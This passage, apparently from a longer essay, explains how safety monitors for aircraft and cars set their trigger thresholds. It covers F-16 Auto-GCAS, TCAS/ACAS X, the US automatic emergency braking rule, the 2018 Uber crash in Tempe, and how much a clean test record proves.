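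Burns's figure of 1.5 seconds "from impact" makes sense as the "available reaction time" in Skoog (2009), *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a NASA presentation on the flight tests. This is how much longer the aircraft could delay its recovery and still clear the ground. The figure cannot literally be the time to impact, because an F-16 in a 45-degree dive at 550 knots loses about 300 metres of height in 1.5 seconds, and even a 7 g pull-up needs about 600 metres.

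A single threshold can work for many dives if it is measured in time instead of height. In the steep dive above, the aircraft descends at about 200 metres per second, so a reserve of 0.25 to 0.8 seconds corresponds to 50 to 160 metres of height. In a shallow dive at 40 metres per second, it corresponds to 10 to 32 metres. The pilots' comfort limit determined how early the system could act. How late it could act depended on errors in the navigation, the terrain map and the autopilot, which the flight tests also measured and which the reserve has to absorb.

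Skoog lists the design criteria in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots can turn the system off. If the system would prevent 98% of crashes when on, but pilots turned it off on a tenth of flights, it would prevent about 88% overall. Triggering later might prevent only 95%, but would save more aircraft if every pilot then left the system on.

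The testers simulated every run before flying it. Their first runs over smooth terrain left at least 4 seconds of available reaction time. They then reduced it to 3, 2 and 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if the crew reached their comfort limit, and concentrated on collecting data where the simulation was poor. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports that the final tests also included low-level flights to look for unwarranted pull-ups. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* mentions later adjustments to the path predictions, recoveries and height buffers, both to widen protection and to reduce nuisance.

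*Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) turns the pilots' standard into a formula. A recovery is nuisance-free if it uses the strongest command allowed and its lowest point exactly touches a buffer above the terrain. A designer can use this to work out when the recovery should start, but someone still has to choose the buffer's height.

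The Air Force began fitting the system in September 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since then. These saves are strong evidence that it triggers early enough in real emergencies, but the count leaves out false alarms and flights with the system switched off.

An F-16 without Auto-GCAS crashed in Michigan in December 2020, killing its pilot. Its older warning system used a sensible rule, which was to alert the pilot when the aircraft's height above ground was no more than the height it would lose in a 4 g pull-up, plus a buffer. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) concludes that the pilot would have received no such alert. The radar altimeter works only within certain attitudes, and the disoriented pilot kept the aircraft outside them until impact, at one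 point diving almost vertically. The system therefore had no height measurement in the kind of dive it was meant to detect, and no choice of buffer would have helped. Auto-GCAS takes its position from satellite and inertial navigation instead, but this aircraft was not receiving satellite data either, so it is unclear whether Auto-GCAS would have saved the pilot.

### Thresholds and costs for airliners

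Two airliners on a collision course have more time to react than a diving fighter, but they depend on their pilots to respond. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which US law has required on most airliners since the early 1990s, issues pilots instructions to climb or descend.

TCAS divides the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed and issues an instruction when the result falls below a threshold. The threshold rises with altitude from 15 to 35 seconds, because a 35-second threshold would cause many needless alerts in the dense traffic near airports. TCAS also uses a distance threshold for aircraft that are near each other but closing slowly. Two aircraft 500 metres apart and closing at 5 metres per second are 100 seconds from meeting, but a slight turn could bring them together much sooner.

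These numbers are based on a standard pilot model, in which the pilot responds to a first instruction after 5 seconds, accelerates vertically at a quarter of g, and settles into a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute. With 15 seconds of warning, this pilot moves the aircraft about 64 metres vertically. A pilot who takes 10 seconds to respond moves it only 26 metres, and analysts may count a vertical separation of less than 30 metres (100 feet) as a near mid-air collision.

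Real pilots sometimes don't follow the instructions. In flight-simulator experiments with aircraft approaching closely spaced parallel runways, pilots departed from the instructions of a modified TCAS in 40% of approaches, and aircraft lost separation more often in those approaches. The pilots seemed to judge the danger by different criteria from the system's. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew followed TCAS and the other followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted it. A later version of TCAS is better at reversing its instruction when one crew does not comply. It also replaced an instruction to adjust vertical speed, which some pilots had followed in the wrong direction, with "level off".

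For ACAS X, a family of systems designed to succeed TCAS, designers choose penalties instead of thresholds. They model an encounter as a Markov decision process, the kind of model behind probabilistic shields, and assign a penalty to a collision, a much smaller one to an alert, and others to events such as reversing an instruction. A computer then works out in advance which action has the lowest expected penalty in each situation.

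Suppose the designers set a penalty of 1 for a collision and 0.01 for an alert. If the chance of a collision is 3% without an alert and 0.5% with one, the expected penalty is 0.03 without an alert and 0.005 + 0.01 = 0.015 with one, so the system alerts. If the designers raise the penalty for an alert to 0.05, the expected penalty with an alert rises to 0.055 and the system waits.

Designers have no reference value for the penalty on an alert, so they tune it in simulation. They run the system through many simulated encounters, generated from a statistical model of recorded air traffic, and count the near collisions and the alerts. They then change the penalties and repeat until both counts are acceptable. This is one of the better cases for tuning a whole system in simulation, because the encounters involve two aircraft and two pilots and no simple formula gives the right penalties. However,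 the penalties then depend on the simulation's assumptions about pilots.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking has to work for drivers who have had no training with it. The US rule, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR), sets the results a car must achieve on a test track and lets the manufacturer choose what triggers the braking. A car travelling at any speed between 10 and 80 km/h must stop without touching a stationary vehicle ahead when the driver does nothing.

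The rule also limits false alarms through two false-activation tests, described in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). In one, the car drives over a steel roadworks plate, which can look like an obstacle to radar. In the other, it drives between two parked vehicles. The car fails if automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more to the peak deceleration that the driver's own braking would produce. A car that braked unnecessarily at 0.24 g for one second would lose about 8 km/h and still comply.

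The two tests for unwanted braking leave out several plausible causes, such as bridges and overhead signs, a low sun ahead, dirty sensors, rain and fog. In 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which wrote the rule, opened investigations into complaints of unexpected braking in some Tesla and Honda cars. Complaints can reveal problems that the track tests miss, but they don't show how often those problems occur, because many drivers never report them.

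The rule's test surface is also dry and has more grip than many roads. A car that can brake at 9 m/s² on that surface needs about 27 metres to stop from 80 km/h. A manufacturer who wanted as few false alarms as possible could have the car start braking at 28 metres and pass. On a wet road that allowed only 5 m/s², the same car would hit the vehicle ahead at about 53 km/h. Manufacturers can't tune the system to a single test speed, though, because the tester can pick any speed in the stated range.

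Drivers have less control over automatic braking than F-16 pilots have over Auto-GCAS. With a few exceptions, such as for police cars and towing, the rule forbids any control that puts the system in a mode where it no longer complies. This keeps annoyed drivers from disabling the protection, but it also removes the pressure that made the designers of Auto-GCAS care so much about nuisance activations, so the false-activation tests have to provide that pressure instead.

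NHTSA issued the rule in May 2024 with a deadline of September 2029. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) report in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that car makers petitioned against it, NHTSA left it largely unchanged that November, and a trade association sued in January 2025. The court put the case on hold while the new administration reviewed the rule. In late November 2026 NHTSA moved to extend the deadline by two years, as it announced in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

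Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, describes the delay as a proposal, so the 2029 date would remain in force until NHTSA finalizes the change. NHTSA's administrator said the technology had progressed less than expected and manufacturers needed time for thorough testing. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), called the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users.

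### One second in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs how the system responded.

Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. They defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³, to prevent a collision. When the system detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began.

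| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The system plans to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane |
| 1.2 | It predicts a bicycle fully in its path, and the one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the system plans to slow gradually |
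| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at about 63 km/h (39 mph) |

The one-second delay used up most of the time that remained. It also came when the car was in an emergency, which by definition already needed more braking than the system's limit. If the hazard was real and nothing else changed, waiting could only increase the braking needed. Auto-GCAS included the delay before a recovery in its prediction, so a longer delay would have made it act earlier.

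Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved her. When the system could not prevent a collision within its braking limits, it was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. Without the delay, it would have done the same a second earlier. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows how much the other parameters mattered. It assumes that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began, its brakes responded at once, and the woman's position did not change.

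| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What the system did | 63 km/h |
| Brake up to 7 m/s², increasing by at most 5 m/s³ | 56 km/h |
| Brake at 7 m/s² immediately | 28 km/h |
| Brake at 9 m/s² immediately, about what police found the car could do | Stops just short |

The limit on how quickly braking could increase, presumably meant for smoothness, would have prevented more slowing than any other parameter in the design. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so even the last response might have ended in a low-speed collision.

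The earlier missed alarm resulted from how the system modeled people. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, so it never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not tell that she was crossing the road. A monitor that relied on the same perception system would have had both errors.

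The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a mobile phone as the probable cause, rather than the delay, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. But the operator was the fallback during the delay, and on the fatal trip she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available again, kept the movement history of reclassified objects, and let its own system use the maximum braking it was allowed to reduce the severity of a collision.

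### How much a clean test record proves

Auto-GCAS has one of the best test records of any shield. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. Such a record limits how high the failure rate is likely to be. If each pull-up fails independently with probability p, the chance that n pull-ups all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A higher failure rate would produce n pull-ups with no failures less than 5% of the time, so the record bounds the failure rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

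For 1,670 pull-ups the bound is 0.18%, or about 1 in 560. Lowering it to one in a million would take three million pull-ups without a failure, or about 185,000 flights at the rate of the test programme. A single failure raises the bound considerably. Altunkaya and Özkol's design avoided the ground in 849 of 850 simulated dives, which they report as a 99.88% success rate, but the true failure rate on such dives could be as high as 0.56%.

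The runs also have to be independent and representative. Test pilots flew many of the F-16 runs at the same few sites, in good order and with a control room ready to call an abort. Repeating a run at the same mountain adds less information than flying one somewhere new. A record of successful pull-ups also bounds only one kind of error, and nuisance activations are another. Even if the 141 flight hours in the final test programme had contained no nuisance activations, the true rate could have been as high as one every 47 hours.

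Engineers can easily simulate three million runs, but the resulting bound applies to the simulator. Suppose the simulator misrepresents one real situation in a thousand, perhaps because it has no pedestrians outside crosswalks or models an altimeter that works at every angle. The real failure rate could then be close to one in a thousand, and more runs of the same simulator would not reveal it. Simulating rare encounters more often than they occur helps with events the designers know about, provided they correct for the true frequencies.

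People can also change their behaviour once a monitor is in place. Auto-GCAS shows the pilot two arrows that converge as a pull-up approaches. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who said the arrows helped them anticipate the system, but the researchers warn that pilots could use the arrows to fly closer to the ground. The design relies on the assumption that pilots fly as they did before they had the system, and engineers cannot test that assumption with data recorded before a monitor enters service.

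### When the guarded component keeps changing

The F-16 system had been in development for more than two decades when Skoog described it in 2009. Engineers were still upgrading it in 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). Learned components can change much faster. Lockheed Martin describes an F-35 fighter test in which engineers took minutes to retrain a model that identifies radio emitters, then reloaded it for the next flight. That model is not a safety monitor, but a team that changed a monitored component that quickly could not collect three million new runs for each version.

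How much the team would have to repeat depends on what the old evidence covered. If a neural network replaced the F-16's pilot, the pull-up tests would still be valid, like the proof behind a Simplex switching rule, as long as the network stayed within the range of dives tested. The nuisance threshold would no longer apply, because it came from human pilots' comfort limits. A network that routinely flew safely with half a second to spare would trigger constant false alarms, and its next version might behave differently. The team would need to measure false alarms after each retraining, which takes much less work than proving that missed alarms are rare.

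Tempe is the harder case because the decision to brake depended on the same perception that classified the woman. Little of the old evidence would still apply after retraining. Engineers can replay recorded hazards through the retrained system, including those that earlier versions missed, but a version that passes may just have learned those recordings. They would also need new cases drawn from a range, as in the braking rule. The F-16 testers started with a wide margin and narrowed it in steps, which would also suit a retrained component, provided the wide margin is safe without relying on the component's output.
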